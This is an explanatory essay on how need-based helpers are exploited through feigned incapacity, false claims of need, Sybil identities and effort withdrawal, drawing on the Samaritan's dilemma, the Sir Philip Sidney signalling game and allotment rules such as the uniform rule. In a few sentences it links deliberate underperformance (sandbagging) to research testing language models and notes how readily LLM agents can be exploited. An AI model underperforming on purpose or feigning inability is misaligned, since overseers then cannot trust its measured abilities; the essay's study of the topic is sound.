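# Feigned Incapacity and False Claims of Need: How Helpful Agents Are Exploited and How They Can Resist

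## Why help that follows need invites pretence

Help tends to go to whoever seems to need it most. Welfare offices pay more to poorer households, teachers spend longer with struggling pupils, and a software assistant may take over more of a job when its user keeps getting it wrong. The *helper* is the agent that decides who gets help and how much, and the *partner* is the agent that seeks or receives it. Either can be a person, an institution, a robot or a language model (an AI program that reads and writes text).

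Giving according to need makes sense because a meal does more good for a hungry person than for someone who has just eaten. But it also gives people a reason to pretend to be hungry. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), gives an everyday example from sickness insurance, where some well-insured workers say they are ill so they can work less.

Software can be a generous helper too. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes tests in which language-model agents did favours for other agents at a rate of 86% when they had fifteen turns to finish their own task. The rate fell to 43% at eight turns, and the favours stopped at four. When the researchers told agents with four turns to help when possible, the rate rose to 87%. The agents volunteered nearly all of those favours and received direct requests in only 7% of tasks. The tests measured willingness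 to help, not exploitation, but an agent that helps this readily is easy to exploit.

### What the helper cannot see

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, separated two gaps in what a helper knows. (Arrow's own terms are "principal" for the party that sets the payment rule and "agent" for the party that acts under it.)

*Hidden action* is something the partner does out of the helper's sight, typically effort. Arrow adds that the result must depend partly on chance, since otherwise the helper could infer the effort from the result. A pupil who fails an exam, for example, may have been lazy or may have been unlucky with the questions.

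*Hidden information* is something the partner knows about its own condition and the helper does not. In Arrow's example, the managers of a factory in a planned economy know how much it can produce, but the planners do not. The managers have reason to hide its full capacity because a low target is easier to meet. Insurers call the two problems moral hazard and adverse selection, though Arrow thought those names fitted only special cases.

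### Four exploits

A partner can make a false claim, as when an applicant with savings writes on the form that they have none. This is *misrepresented need*, and it relies on hidden information. An applicant who has forgotten an old bank account writes the same false sentence, but that is an honest error, and a smaller benefit would not have prevented it.

A partner can also underperform on purpose or deny an ability it has. This is *feigned incapacity*, or sandbagging, and Arrow's factory managers have a motive for it. When a partner underperforms, the helper is judging behaviour instead of words, so the evidence looks stronger than it is. Poor sleep, a misread instruction or a real disability can produce the same low score as a deliberate failure.

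One partner can also appear as several, which computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*. Each identity may make a modest, plausible claim, so that only the number of claimants is false. Innocent mistakes can also produce wrong counts, as when a clerk enters one family twice, or when two brothers with the same surname and address look like one man with two files.

Finally, a partner can do less because a helper will make up the difference. This is called *effort withdrawal*, and it requires no lie. Someone who is exhausted or has lost hope also does less, but would do so whether or not help was coming.

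All four differ from error and real weakness in how the partner would respond if looking weak were no longer rewarded. An exploiter would change its behaviour, while a mistaken or truly weak partner would not. A helper can rarely test this on a single partner and has to guess from one form or one score.

### A worked example

Suppose a partner needs 10 meals and can produce up to 10 itself. Each meal it produces costs it effort worth 0.3 of a meal. The helper waits to see how many meals the partner has made and then fills a share *k* of the gap. A partner that makes *x* meals ends up with

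*x* + *k*(10 − *x*) − 0.3*x* = 10*k* + (0.7 − *k*)*x*

At *k* = 0.8, a partner that idles gets 8, and one that works as hard as it can gets 7 (ten meals, less 3 for the effort). At *k* = 0.6, idling brings 6 and working still brings 7. Each meal the partner gets for itself adds 1, but reduces the help it receives by *k* and takes 0.3 in effort, so working is better only when *k* is below 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If each meal takes *c* in effort, the threshold is 1 − *c*.

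Crossing that threshold leaves the helper much worse off. At *k* = 0.8, the partner gains one meal by idling, and the helper gives away 8 meals that it would otherwise have kept.

Keeping *k* below the threshold also leaves real need unmet. At *k* = 0.6, a partner that truly cannot produce anything, the kind the scheme was meant to help, receives only 6 of the 10 meals it needs. The helper also may not know where the threshold lies, because it depends on how much the partner minds the effort, which the helper cannot observe. A partner that minds the effort of producing a meal as much as losing half a meal will already idle at *k* = 0.6.

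Now change one thing. Instead of waiting for the result, the helper sets a short test beforehand, estimates from the score how many meals the partner can make, and hands over a share *k* of the predicted gap before the work begins. A capable partner that deliberately scores zero collects 10*k* meals. It then makes the other 10(1 − *k*) itself, at a cost of 3(1 − *k*), and ends with

10 − 3(1 − *k*) = 7 + 3*k*

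An honest partner ends with 7. Feigning leaves the partner better off at every *k* above zero, with 7.3 at *k* = 0.1 and 8.8 at *k* = 0.6. There is no longer a threshold because failing a test, unlike idling, sacrifices no meals. The only drawbacks are some embarrassment and perhaps a risk of discovery, and the partner does better to fail unless these outweigh 3*k*. This result assumes that the helper cannot withdraw its help. A helper that kept watching might notice that a partner who scored zero was producing nine meals.

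### The Samaritan's dilemma

In both versions the helper follows a fixed formula. A helper that cares about its partner can face the same problem even without a formula and when nothing is hidden. The American economist James Buchanan described this in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, which the *Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. In his game, two players have two choices each. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the helper's ranking first. They are given as Sescon reproduces them in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*.

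| | Partner works | Partner idles |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper helps** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Helper does not help** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the partner does, the helper prefers to help. Helping gives it a payoff of 4 rather than 2 if the partner works, and 3 rather than 1 if the partner idles. The partner can see this, and once help is certain it prefers to idle. The helper therefore ends up helping an idle partner, though it would have preferred to help one who works.

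The helper could announce that idlers will receive nothing. But if the partner idles anyway, the helper gets 3 by helping and only 1 by carrying out the threat. A partner that knows the helper cares expects it to help, so the announcement changes nothing. Sescon shows that the outcome is the same whichever player moves first. Flatly refusing to help would get the partner working but leave the helper with 2, less than the 3 it gets by helping an idler.

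A binding rule against helping an idle partner would change the result. The partner would have to choose between working with help (3) and idling without it (1), so it would work, and the helper would get 4. But if the partner did idle, the helper would want to break the rule. Schmidtchen (1999), in *To Help or not to Help*, calls this a time-inconsistency problem and examines three solutions, which are punishing the partner over repeated rounds, recasting the game as a sequence of moves, and delegating the decision to someone else. In Schmidtchen's analysis, only delegation works, because a delegate who follows instructions need not act on the helper's preference for helping an idle partner (3) over refusing (1).

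Buchanan also described a passive version, in which the helper gives if the partner idles and would sooner give nothing if it works. Here the order of moves does matter. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, works it out for a partner that chooses its effort *x* and a helper that chooses a gift *y*. If the gift comes first, the partner takes it as settled and works until further effort no longer improves its own payoff *U*, that is, until ∂*U*/∂*x* = 0. The helper would have picked the same effort for it. If the partner moves first, it also takes into account how its effort will change the gift:

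∂*U*/∂*x* + (∂*U*/∂*y*)(d*y*/d*x*) = 0

The term d*y*/d*x* is negative because money matters more to a partner that has earned less, and a caring helper responds by giving more. So the partner stops working when more work would still be worth doing for its own sake, and in effect extorts a larger gift by idling.

A helper sometimes does better by moving last. Under Gary Becker's "rotten kid theorem", parents should hand out money last, so that a selfish child gains by raising the income of the whole family. Dijkstra finds that moving first suits a helper whose partner's effort affects, on balance, only the partner, while moving last suits one whose partner cannot change the rate at which the helper trades its own payoff against the partner's.

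Perozek (2005), in *Escaping the Samaritan's Dilemma*, stresses that a caring parent faces the problem even when the parent can see everything the child does, because the parent cannot credibly make later help conditional. In Perozek's two-period model, a child divides its time between education and work, knowing that a parent will step in if it ends up poor. The child spends 0.31 of its time on education when the parent can settle everything in advance, but 0.265, about 15% less, when the parent can only give cash and cannot commit. The parameters are partly arbitrary, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Bruce and Waldman, in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, also use a two-period family model and find that children may consume too much early on because it raises what they receive later.

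Commitment also gives us a way to tell exploitation of a helper from the helper's own generosity. *Altruism and Time Consistency* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1988), whose examples include a social bureau and its client, defines a free-rider as someone whose strategic behaviour makes others give more than they would have chosen if they could have committed beforehand (quoted in Perozek). By that definition, a large gift is not a sign of exploitation if the helper would have promised it anyway.

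According to Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, Buchanan thought helpers could bind themselves through an ethic of individual responsibility and through institutions that keep personal involvement out of welfare decisions. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* uses an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s as evidence on how private organisations can adopt such rules. A helper can also tie the help to something the partner must do. Perozek reports Bruce and Waldman's result that a parent who does this can do as well as one with full power to commit, but only if the parent can dictate the level of the behaviour. Paying the college does not make the student study, so hidden action is again a problem.

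*Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* concludes that more altruistic helpers are less likely to hold out. Giving in to one partner may also attract others. FEE, a free-market think tank in the United States, recalls Buchanan's example of a teacher who raises one student's grade after a complaint, which leads to more complaints.

The argument has two limits. First, as the economics publication ProMarket points out, a helper that is content to see its partner idle has no dilemma. Buchanan assumed a helper that gives in order to change what the partner does. Second, in Sescon's account, the dilemma arises only where help substitutes for effort, which it does not always do. Sescon imagines a farming household that works four hours a day and still goes short of food. Food aid that just covers the shortfall leaves the four hours unchanged. More food than that may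 cut them to two, while a tractor and training may raise them to eight if the household has land to spare.

A helper can also be too wary. *A Dynamic Model of Altruistically-Motivated Transfers* describes a "Prodigal-Son dilemma", in which a rich donor leaves a recipient in poverty because the donor expects the recipient to squander the money and come back for more. The same inability to commit deprives the recipient of help that the donor would have liked to give.

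### Signals, rules and errors

*Cheap talk* is a message that uses up nothing the sender values and that nobody can check, such as "I cannot manage this alone". A *costly signal* does use up something the sender values, and it can carry information if pretenders are less willing to give that thing up than the needy are. In a *separating equilibrium*, needy and non-needy partners behave differently and keep doing so, which lets the helper tell them apart. The test for meals leads to a *pooling equilibrium*, in which both kinds of partner behave alike, because capable partners score zero along with the incapable ones.

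A rule is *incentive-compatible* if no partner gains by misreporting. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the economist Leonid Hurwicz with introducing the idea in 1972. The meal test is not incentive-compatible at any *k* above zero, as long as a partner loses nothing by failing.

A helper that guesses wrong makes either an *inclusion error*, by helping someone who does not qualify, or an *exclusion error*, by refusing someone who does. A helper that refused everyone with a score of zero would never reward a partner for faking that score, but it would also refuse every partner that really could not produce a meal.

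Evidence on how often partners take these opportunities comes from very different fields. Biologists have watched young animals beg, which shows how far need can be exaggerated outside human institutions. Economists have studied applicants to aid programmes, where the money is real but true need is hard to establish. Clinicians have built tests to distinguish patients who are unable to do a task from those who are unwilling, and researchers now try similar methods on language models. Laboratory experiments are less realistic, but the experimenter knows what each partner could have done. The newest studies put language models in the role of helper, in some cases with goods or money to hand out.

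## Signalling games: when a plea for help can be believed

A capable partner could cheat on the meal test because failing it carried no penalty. Asking for help often carries no penalty either, so a helper has little reason to believe the request. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a solution, the *handicap principle*. It holds that when two animals have conflicting interests, a signal is reliable only if sending it handicaps the sender. The usual example is the peacock's train, which on this view impresses females because a weak male could not sustain one.

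In 1991 the British biologist John Maynard Smith applied the idea to need in a small game named after Sir Philip Sidney, a sixteenth-century statesman. As the story goes, Sidney lay wounded after a battle and gave his water to another soldier whose need was greater. Natural selection does not obviously favour such generosity. In an interview for the archive Web of Stories, Maynard Smith explains that the game therefore makes the soldier Sidney's brother, which gives Sidney a stake in the soldier's survival.

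### The game, step by step

The helper has one flask of water and cannot divide it. Whoever drinks it gets a payoff of 1, which stands for certain survival.

1. Chance makes the partner needy with probability *m* and healthy otherwise. Only the partner knows which.
2. The partner either sends a signal, at a cost *c*, or stays silent. It pays *c* whether or not help follows.
3. The helper notices the signal or the silence, and gives the water or keeps it.

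A helper that gives the water away loses *d*. The water is worth *a* to a needy partner and a smaller amount, *b*, to a healthy one. Each player also counts the other's payoff as part of its own, at a rate *r*. In biology *r* is relatedness, which is 0.5 between parent and child. It can also stand for any shared interest, such as that of a mated pair, according to Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*

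This is the additive-cost version of the game, in which the signal subtracts *c* from the sender's payoff. Bergstrom and Lachmann report similar results for a multiplicative version, in which the signal removes a fraction of the sender's chance of survival.

The helper's choice is the simpler one. Giving to a needy partner earns the helper *ra* and costs it *d*, so it should give if *ra* is more than *d*. By the same reasoning it should refuse a healthy partner if *rb* is less than *d*. A helper that wants to treat the two differently therefore needs

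*rb* < *d* < *ra*

Now suppose the helper gives only when it gets a signal. A needy partner that asks gains *a* and pays *c*. It also takes *d* from a relative, which it feels as a loss of *rd*. Asking pays if *a* − *rd* − *c* is above zero. A healthy partner does the same sum with *b* in place of *a*, and stays silent if the result is below zero. The signal is honest when both conditions hold:

*b* − *rd* < *c* < *a* − *rd*

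With *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.3, *d* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the helper wants to give to a needy partner, since *ra* = 0.4 is more than *d*, and to refuse a healthy one, since *rb* = 0.15 is less. Because *rd* = 0.1, *c* must lie between 0.2 and 0.7 for only needy partners to ask. If *c* were below 0.2, healthy partners would ask too, and if it were above 0.7, even needy ones would not ask.

The lower limit equals what a healthy partner would gain by lying if the signal did the sender no harm. If *b* drops to 0.09, that gain becomes 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01. A healthy partner would then lose by taking the water, because its half-share in the helper's loss outweighs its own benefit. It therefore has no reason to lie, so the signal is honest even if sending it does no harm.

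So signalling costs are needed only where the two sides disagree, which with these values of *d* and *r* is when *b* is between 0.1 (*rd*) and 0.4 (*d*/*r*). Below that range a healthy partner does not want the water, and above it the helper would want to give it anyway.

The free signal worked because the partner cared about the helper. Applicants to an aid office may not care about its budget, even if the office cares about them. If the partner's *r* is zero while the helper's stays at 0.5, the honest range for the original example rises to 0.3–0.8. A free claim is then unsafe whenever a healthy applicant has anything to gain.

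### When honesty costs more than it is worth

A signal can be perfectly honest and still be a bad bargain. In their 1997 paper, Bergstrom and Lachmann compared the honest equilibrium with one in which nobody signals and the helper acts on the average. Without signals, the helper should give to everyone if

*d* < *r*(*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*)

and to nobody otherwise. In the example with *b* = 0.3, it should give to everyone once more than 20% of partners are needy. The table applies their formulas to that example, with the cheapest signal that keeps healthy partners quiet (*c* = 0.2). Each payoff includes the player's half-share in the other's.

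| Partners in need | Helper, honest signals | Helper, no signals | Partner, honest signals | Partner, no signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (without signals, helper keeps) | 1.335 | 1.325 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 25% (without signals, helper gives) | 1.313 | 1.300 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 50% (without signals, helper gives) | 1.275 | 1.300 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

When few partners are needy, honest signalling benefits both the helper and the partner. When 25% are needy, it still benefits the helper but leaves the partner worse off. When more than a third are needy, both would be better off if nobody signalled.

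The loss needed to keep a signal honest does not depend on how useful honesty is. A sender must lose at least as much by signalling as a healthy partner would gain by lying, however few healthy partners there are. But the signal's value depends on how often it changes what the helper does. When half the partners are needy, every needy partner loses 0.2 by signalling so that the helper can avoid giving water to the healthy half, who would also have benefited from it somewhat.

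Neither side can end the signalling alone. A helper that expects signals assumes a silent partner is healthy, so a needy partner that stops signalling goes thirsty. The partner can't tell the helper that it has given up signalling altogether.

The problem is worse in Johnstone and Grafen's (1992) version of the game, in which need varies continuously and partners can choose how strongly to signal. Bergstrom and Lachmann calculate that honest signals then leave both sides worse off than no signals whenever *r* is below about 0.816, which covers most relationships in nature. At *r* = 0.5, their formulas give the partner an average signalling cost of 0.0625, while the information is worth only about 0.036 to it.

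Even a very rare kind of partner can force everyone to use more burdensome signals, because the signals must be burdensome enough to stop that kind from lying. Bergstrom and Lachmann would expect the common partners to use less burdensome signals and let the rare kind cheat, and their analysis suggests that this can also be stable. A helper may do better to tolerate a few false claims than to burden every honest partner to prevent them.

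### Cheap signals that are partly honest

*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes a cycle that arises when sending the signal reduces the sender's payoff, but by less than the 0.2 that honesty requires. If helpers trust the signal, healthy partners start sending it. Once everyone sends it, helpers stop giving if need is rare. Healthy partners then lose by signalling, so they stop, and the signal becomes worth trusting again.

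This cycle centres on a *hybrid equilibrium*, in which some healthy partners lie and helpers grant only some of the requests. The equilibrium exists only if the helper wants to treat the two kinds of partner differently, the signal is too easy to send to deter every healthy partner from lying, and need is rare enough that an uninformed helper would keep the water.

The running example meets these conditions with *m* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.1. Healthy partners will lie some of the time only if lying and silence pay equally well. That happens when the helper grants a share *q* of requests such that

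*q*(*b* − *rd*) = *c*

which gives *q* = 0.5. The helper, for its part, will sometimes give and sometimes refuse only if both pay equally well. For that, the chance that a request is genuine must be

(*d* − *rb*) / (*r*(*a* − *b*)) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2

Out of 100 partners, all 10 needy ones ask for help, and so do 40 of the 90 healthy ones. The helper grants half of these 50 requests without knowing which 10 are genuine. A partner who doesn't ask must be healthy, while one who asks has a 20% chance of being needy, up from 10% before the request.

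That is real information, but it doesn't benefit the helper, which is indifferent between granting a request and ignoring it. In this example, the helper does slightly worse than it would with no signals at all (1.30 against 1.325), because it shares in the losses its partners take by asking. The partners do slightly better (1.175 against 1.15).

In a dispute of this kind, lowering the signal's cost, *c*, makes it less effective. Since *q* is proportional to *c*, halving *c* halves the partner's chance of success, and as *c* approaches zero, where the signal becomes cheap talk, the helper grants almost no water.

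Even if one of these patterns is stable, few populations may ever reach it. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, criticise biologists for often proving that a behaviour is stable and then assuming that evolution could have produced it.

Kane and Zollman tested this on 1,000 randomly chosen versions of the Sidney game in which full honesty was stable. They started each version from 1,000 random populations and let the more successful strategies spread. In almost half of the versions, hardly any populations ended up with fully honest signalling. Populations reached the hybrid much more often in a comparable set of games whose signals harmed the sender less. When players could choose between a less harmful signal and a more harmful one, the hybrid was the likelier outcome in the vast majority of cases. Full honesty was likelier only where both signals did the sender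 very little harm.

Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* reports a similar result for a model of education as a signal to employers, in which full separation rarely emerges and partly honest mixtures matter more. These simulations leave out mutation and luck, and Kane and Zollman allow only two levels of need. It is also unclear how common hybrids are in nature, and Kane and Zollman note that one could easily be mistaken for an honest system with some noise.

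### What a lie would cost

In the Sidney game, everyone who signals loses the same amount, *c*. If that loss can differ between partners, honesty requires two separate conditions. In the running example, a healthy partner must lose more than 0.2 by signalling, and a needy partner must lose less than 0.7. The needy partner's loss could be zero or even negative, meaning that the signal would be worth sending for its own sake. Healthy partners are kept honest by the loss they would suffer if they lied, which no one suffers when everyone is honest.

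*Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, uses paper wasps as a real example of honest signalling. Broken spots on a wasp's face indicate that it fights well. The markings probably take few resources to grow, but other wasps attack a weak wasp more often if it has them. A fine for false benefit claims could work in the same way, whereas ordeals, such as a long wait to apply, also burden honest applicants.

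Much of the argument over the handicap principle concerns begging. An influential model by Charles Godfray implied that a chick's honest begging must be costly, and later theorists worked out that the cost should be proportional to what the parent loses by feeding it. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, traced this result to an assumption that begging costs hungry and well-fed chicks the same. They let the cost depend on the chick's condition and found that a cost proportional to the chick's own gain would also keep begging honest.

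In fact any weighted mixture of the two works. If both coefficients of relatedness in the model are one half, the cost that an honest chick pays can be

1.5*w* × (parent's loss) + 0.75(1 − *w*) × (chick's gain)

for any weight *w*. Loss and gain here are measured against the amount of food that the least needy chick would get. At *w* = 1 this is the older result. At *w* = 5 it becomes 7.5 times the loss minus 3 times the gain, which is negative for a chick that gains more than two and a half times what its parent loses. There are infinitely many honest equilibria, so measuring what begging costs a chick cannot on its own show whether the chick is honest.

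Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extended the argument to a broad class of signalling games. Suppose a partner in condition *q* gets a benefit *B* from an amount of help *z*, and the helper would like to give it the amount *ẑ*. In the additive case, signalling must change the partner's payoff by

*T* = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

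The second term cancels the benefit of asking for slightly more than *ẑ*. The third, with *ε* above zero, makes *ẑ* the partner's best request rather than its worst. Only these two terms keep the partner honest. The first term, *D*(*q*), is what an honest partner pays or receives, and it can take any value.

Many biologists came to believe that honest signals had to be costly because a mathematical model published by Alan Grafen in 1990 appeared to prove it. Számadó and colleagues attribute that result to two additional assumptions, that costs always rise with the strength of the signal and that the lowest-quality signallers bear no cost. Together these assumptions rule out from the start any signal that is free or profitable to send.

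In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) had 196 students in Budapest play a game in which senders of high or low quality chose between a weak signal and a strong one. Every sender wanted a resource worth 1,200 forints. Receivers earned the same amount by giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

Honesty reached 71% in the set of treatments where switching to the strong signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints and high-quality senders only 200. It was 56% when the switch cost everyone 1,500, and 49% when it was free. The experimenters also varied what high-quality senders paid for the strong signal, from a charge of 100 forints to a reward of 100, but this made no significant difference.

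The result supports the idea that the price of lying matters most, but a swing of 200 forints is small next to a prize of 1,200, and a larger charge might have had some effect. Honesty was also far from complete, since even in the most favourable treatments receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Finally, the game was about quality, so it tests the logic of the argument and not how people behave when they ask for help.

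Számadó and colleagues want biologists to abandon the handicap principle. Chisausky, Bergstrom, Zollman and colleagues agree that honest signals can be free, but they think the critics have given outsiders the false impression that costly signalling is illogical. In their view, how much honest signallers lose is a matter of degree. They lose almost nothing if a signal's cost rises steeply at the point where it would become a lie, but they all lose something if it rises gently. The two camps agree on the mathematics, and both positions offer helpers the same practical lesson, which is to make false claims more burdensome without adding to the burden of true ones.

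### Agents that learn to give without a signal

Most of this work starts with a fixed set of strategies. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) instead let two software agents learn the Sidney game by trial and error. The partner could stay silent, send a weak signal (*c* = 0.25) or send a strong one (*c* = 0.75), and the helper could give the water or keep it. Signalling multiplied the partner's chance of survival by 1 − *c*, and a thirsty partner that got no water always died (*a* = 1).

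Each agent used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate *Q* of what each action is worth and revises it after every round:

new *Q* = old *Q* + *α*(reward + *γ* × best next *Q* − old *Q*)

The learning rate *α* sets how fast the estimate moves, and the discount rate *γ* sets how much future rewards count. The reward was the agent's own payoff plus *r* times the other's. Each pair played 500 rounds, choosing at random in the first 50, and the researchers ran 1,000 pairs for each setting. The table gives the results for *α* = 0.9 and *γ* = 0.1, the combination that worked best, with the paper's survival chances converted into *d* and *b*.

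| *r* | *d* | *b* | Helper's most common strategy | Partner learned to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Always keep (97.1% of runs) | 83.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Always give (94.6%) | 46.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Always give (48.2%) | 82.4% |

Helpers tended to give when *r* times the average benefit exceeded *d*, the same rule that applies to a helper that gets no signals. In the second setting, nearly all helpers learned to give every time. But more than half of the partners did not learn to stay silent, so the complete pattern, in which the partner stays silent and the helper gives anyway, can have appeared in at most 46.1% of runs. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi explain that when a helper nearly always gives, a weak signal looks more worthwhile than it is.

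In the third setting, the helper had less to gain from choosing correctly. With a partner that was not thirsty, giving beat keeping by 0.175, compared with 0.62 in the second setting. Another 38.5% of helpers alternated between giving and keeping. A low discount rate gave better results at every learning rate. In the first setting, the share of helpers that learned to keep fell to 80.9% with slow learning and a high discount rate.

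Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's tests cannot establish their conclusion that the game gives partners no incentive to signal honestly. In each run the partner was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so the helper had nothing to learn from a signal. The helper's best choice also did not depend on thirst in any of the three settings. In the first it should refuse even a thirsty partner, and in the other two it should give even to a partner that is not thirsty. Their theoretical argument compares the partner's payoffs while holding the helper's action fixed, whereas in Maynard Smith's honest equilibrium the helper gives because of the signal. The study does show that agents with enough shared interest can learn to help without being asked.

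### What the helper has to know

The helper in the basic Sidney game doesn't know whether its partner is needy, but it acts as if it knew everything else: what the water is worth to each kind of partner, what the sender loses by signalling, how far their interests overlap and how common need is. A parent bird, for example, can do this without calculating anything if natural selection has already removed the parents that responded badly. An aid office or a software assistant facing a new group of partners has no such history of selection to rely on.

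What the helper needs to know depends on its strategy. If signals are fully honest, it can ignore how common need is, because each signal shows whether that partner is needy. But it must know how much lying would lower a healthy partner's payoff. Suppose that in the running example the same cry lowers one healthy partner's payoff by 0.25 and another's by only 0.1. The second will lie, and the helper cannot tell the two apart. A helper that ignores signals doesn't need to know the effect of lying, but it must know how common need is. It should give to everyone if 25% of partners are needy, but not if only 15% are.

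Feedback can make up for some missing knowledge. The Budapest students learned the sender's true type after every round. The software helpers received a reward that included their partner's payoff, so they could discover how a refusal had affected their partner. A welfare office seldom finds out what happened to the people it turned away.

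## Allocation rules that remove the reward for exaggeration

In the Sidney game the helper can only give the water or keep it, but many helpers can also write the rules. An aid office decides in advance how it will allocate food based on claims, which claims it will check and what happens to people who make false ones. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies which rules work well when partners know things the helper does not and use that knowledge for their own benefit.

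### The revelation principle

A helper could choose from endless rules, asking partners to fill in forms, bid, queue or haggle. By the *revelation principle*, it needs to consider only incentive-compatible rules, because they can achieve whatever any other rule can. Suppose that under some rule every partner does best by claiming twice what it needs. The helper could instead ask for the true need, double the figure itself and then apply the old rule. An honest partner now gets what it used to get by doubling. Lying can't get it a better outcome, because it could already have had any outcome a lie would bring by making a different claim under the old rule, where doubling was its best choice.

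That may still be much less than the helper could achieve if it knew everyone's needs. The helper also has to stick to the rule it announced and know enough about its partners to work out how they would behave. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, point out that a helper that does not know the distribution of its partners' needs cannot use the principle to build one rule that keeps everybody honest in every case.

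Payments would make the problem much easier. Suppose two clinics want the same generator, which is worth 6 to the first and 9 to the second. If the highest bidder wins and pays the losing bid, the first clinic could win by bidding 10, but it would pay 9 for something worth 6. A food bank can hardly run such an auction, because charging for food defeats its purpose and a poor household would bid little however hungry it was. Without payments, claiming 10 carries no more penalty than claiming 6. Dai and colleagues explain that in a one-off allocation without payments, generally no rule both keeps partners honest and gives the goods to those who benefit most. The exceptions need some other reason for partners not to exaggerate.

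### Dividing a limited supply

Suppose an aid office has 10 meals to divide between a small household that needs 5 and a large one that needs 10. If both claim honestly and the office divides the meals in proportion to their claims, the small household gets 3.33 and the large one gets 6.67, which is two-thirds of what each needs.

But if the small household claims 10, it gets 5, which is all it needs. The large household would then want to claim 20, and the small one could match that. If the form sets a maximum, both households claim it and get 5 each.

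The office could instead give each household what it asks for, up to a cap of 5. The small household gets its 5 meals by telling the truth. The large household gets only half of what it needs, 1.67 meals less than under proportional division with honest claims. But claims would not have stayed honest under proportional division, and inflated claims would have led to the same result as the cap.

With more households, the cap can adjust to the claims. This is the *uniform rule*, which the economist Yves Sprumont analysed in 1991. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2023), in *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules*, give the formula. When needs add up to more than the supply, a partner with need *p* receives

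min(*p*, *λ*)

where the helper chooses the cap *λ* so that the shares add up to the supply. With 12 meals and needs of 2, 5 and 10, *λ* is 5 and the households get 2, 5 and 5. A household below the cap already has what it wants. One above the cap changes nothing by claiming more, and it loses meals if it claims less than 5.

Earlier work established that the uniform rule is the only one that is efficient, treats identical partners alike and never rewards a lie. *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (Chen, 2026) extends this kind of result to a wide range of symmetric limits on how the helper may divide the total, for groups of two to six.

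Arribillaga and Bonifacio look at a weaker standard, which rules out only *obvious* lies. They call a lie obvious if its worst possible result is better than the worst possible result of honesty. Proportional division fails even this test. The rules that pass it and meet some basic conditions of efficiency and fairness give small claimants all they ask for and everyone else at least an equal share. They can still give more of the remainder to the neediest. With 12 meals and needs of 2, 5 and 10, a helper could guarantee 4 meals to each of the larger households and split the last 2 in proportion to their unmet need, for totals of about 4.3 and 5.7. The household that needs 5 could still gain by claiming 10. It might not notice, because it could end up with only 4 whichever claim it made, but this protection disappears once households learn what the others are claiming.

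All of these results assume that partners have *single-peaked preferences*, meaning that each has an ideal amount and does not want more than that. This assumption is least plausible for money, and it also fails for a household that can sell spare meals. With 12 meals and needs of 5 and 10, the uniform rule gives 5 and 7. If the household that needs 5 can sell its surplus, it claims 12 and gets 6. When everyone wants as much as possible, the rule divides equally, regardless of need.

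### Partners who arrive one at a time

An aid office often has to answer one request before it sees the next. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the American nonprofit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and relied on what health facilities said they needed. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, study this kind of problem. Their helper visits partners in turn, knows how likely each level of need is, and wants to avoid leaving anyone with a small fraction of what they need. A partner that needs *d* and receives *x* gets a payoff of

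min(*x*, *d*) − *α* × max(*x* − *d*, 0)

so each unit it lacks costs it 1 and each surplus unit costs it *α*, perhaps for storage or disposal.

They prove that every honest rule without an element of chance amounts to a menu. The helper decides which amounts are available, and each partner gets the one it would have picked. If the menu has a gap between *v* and *u*, partners whose needs fall in the gap take *v* when they need less than

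*τ* = (*v* + *αu*) / (1 + *α*)

and *u* when they need more. Suppose the helper offers anything up to 2 units, or exactly 6, and *α* is 3. The dividing line is then 5. A partner that needs 5 gets a payoff of 2 from taking 2 units, and also from taking 6, since it can use five of them and the spare one costs it 3.

A cap is a menu without gaps. For two partners, Salamat and colleagues prove that some cap is the best honest rule of this kind if *α* is small enough. It is small enough if larger needs are at least as likely as smaller ones over the range the helper can supply, and a surplus unit harms a partner no more than a missing one.

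A cap can be the wrong choice when a surplus is heavily penalized. In one of their examples, the helper has 0.45 units, the second partner is likely to need a lot, and *α* is 10 for the first partner. The best cap, about 0.169, scores roughly 0.35 on the helper's measure of fairness. A menu that lets the first partner take any amount up to 0.071, or exactly 0.176, scores about 0.37. Most partners that need around 0.15 take 0.071 because 0.176 would leave them with a surplus, and this saves stock for the second partner.

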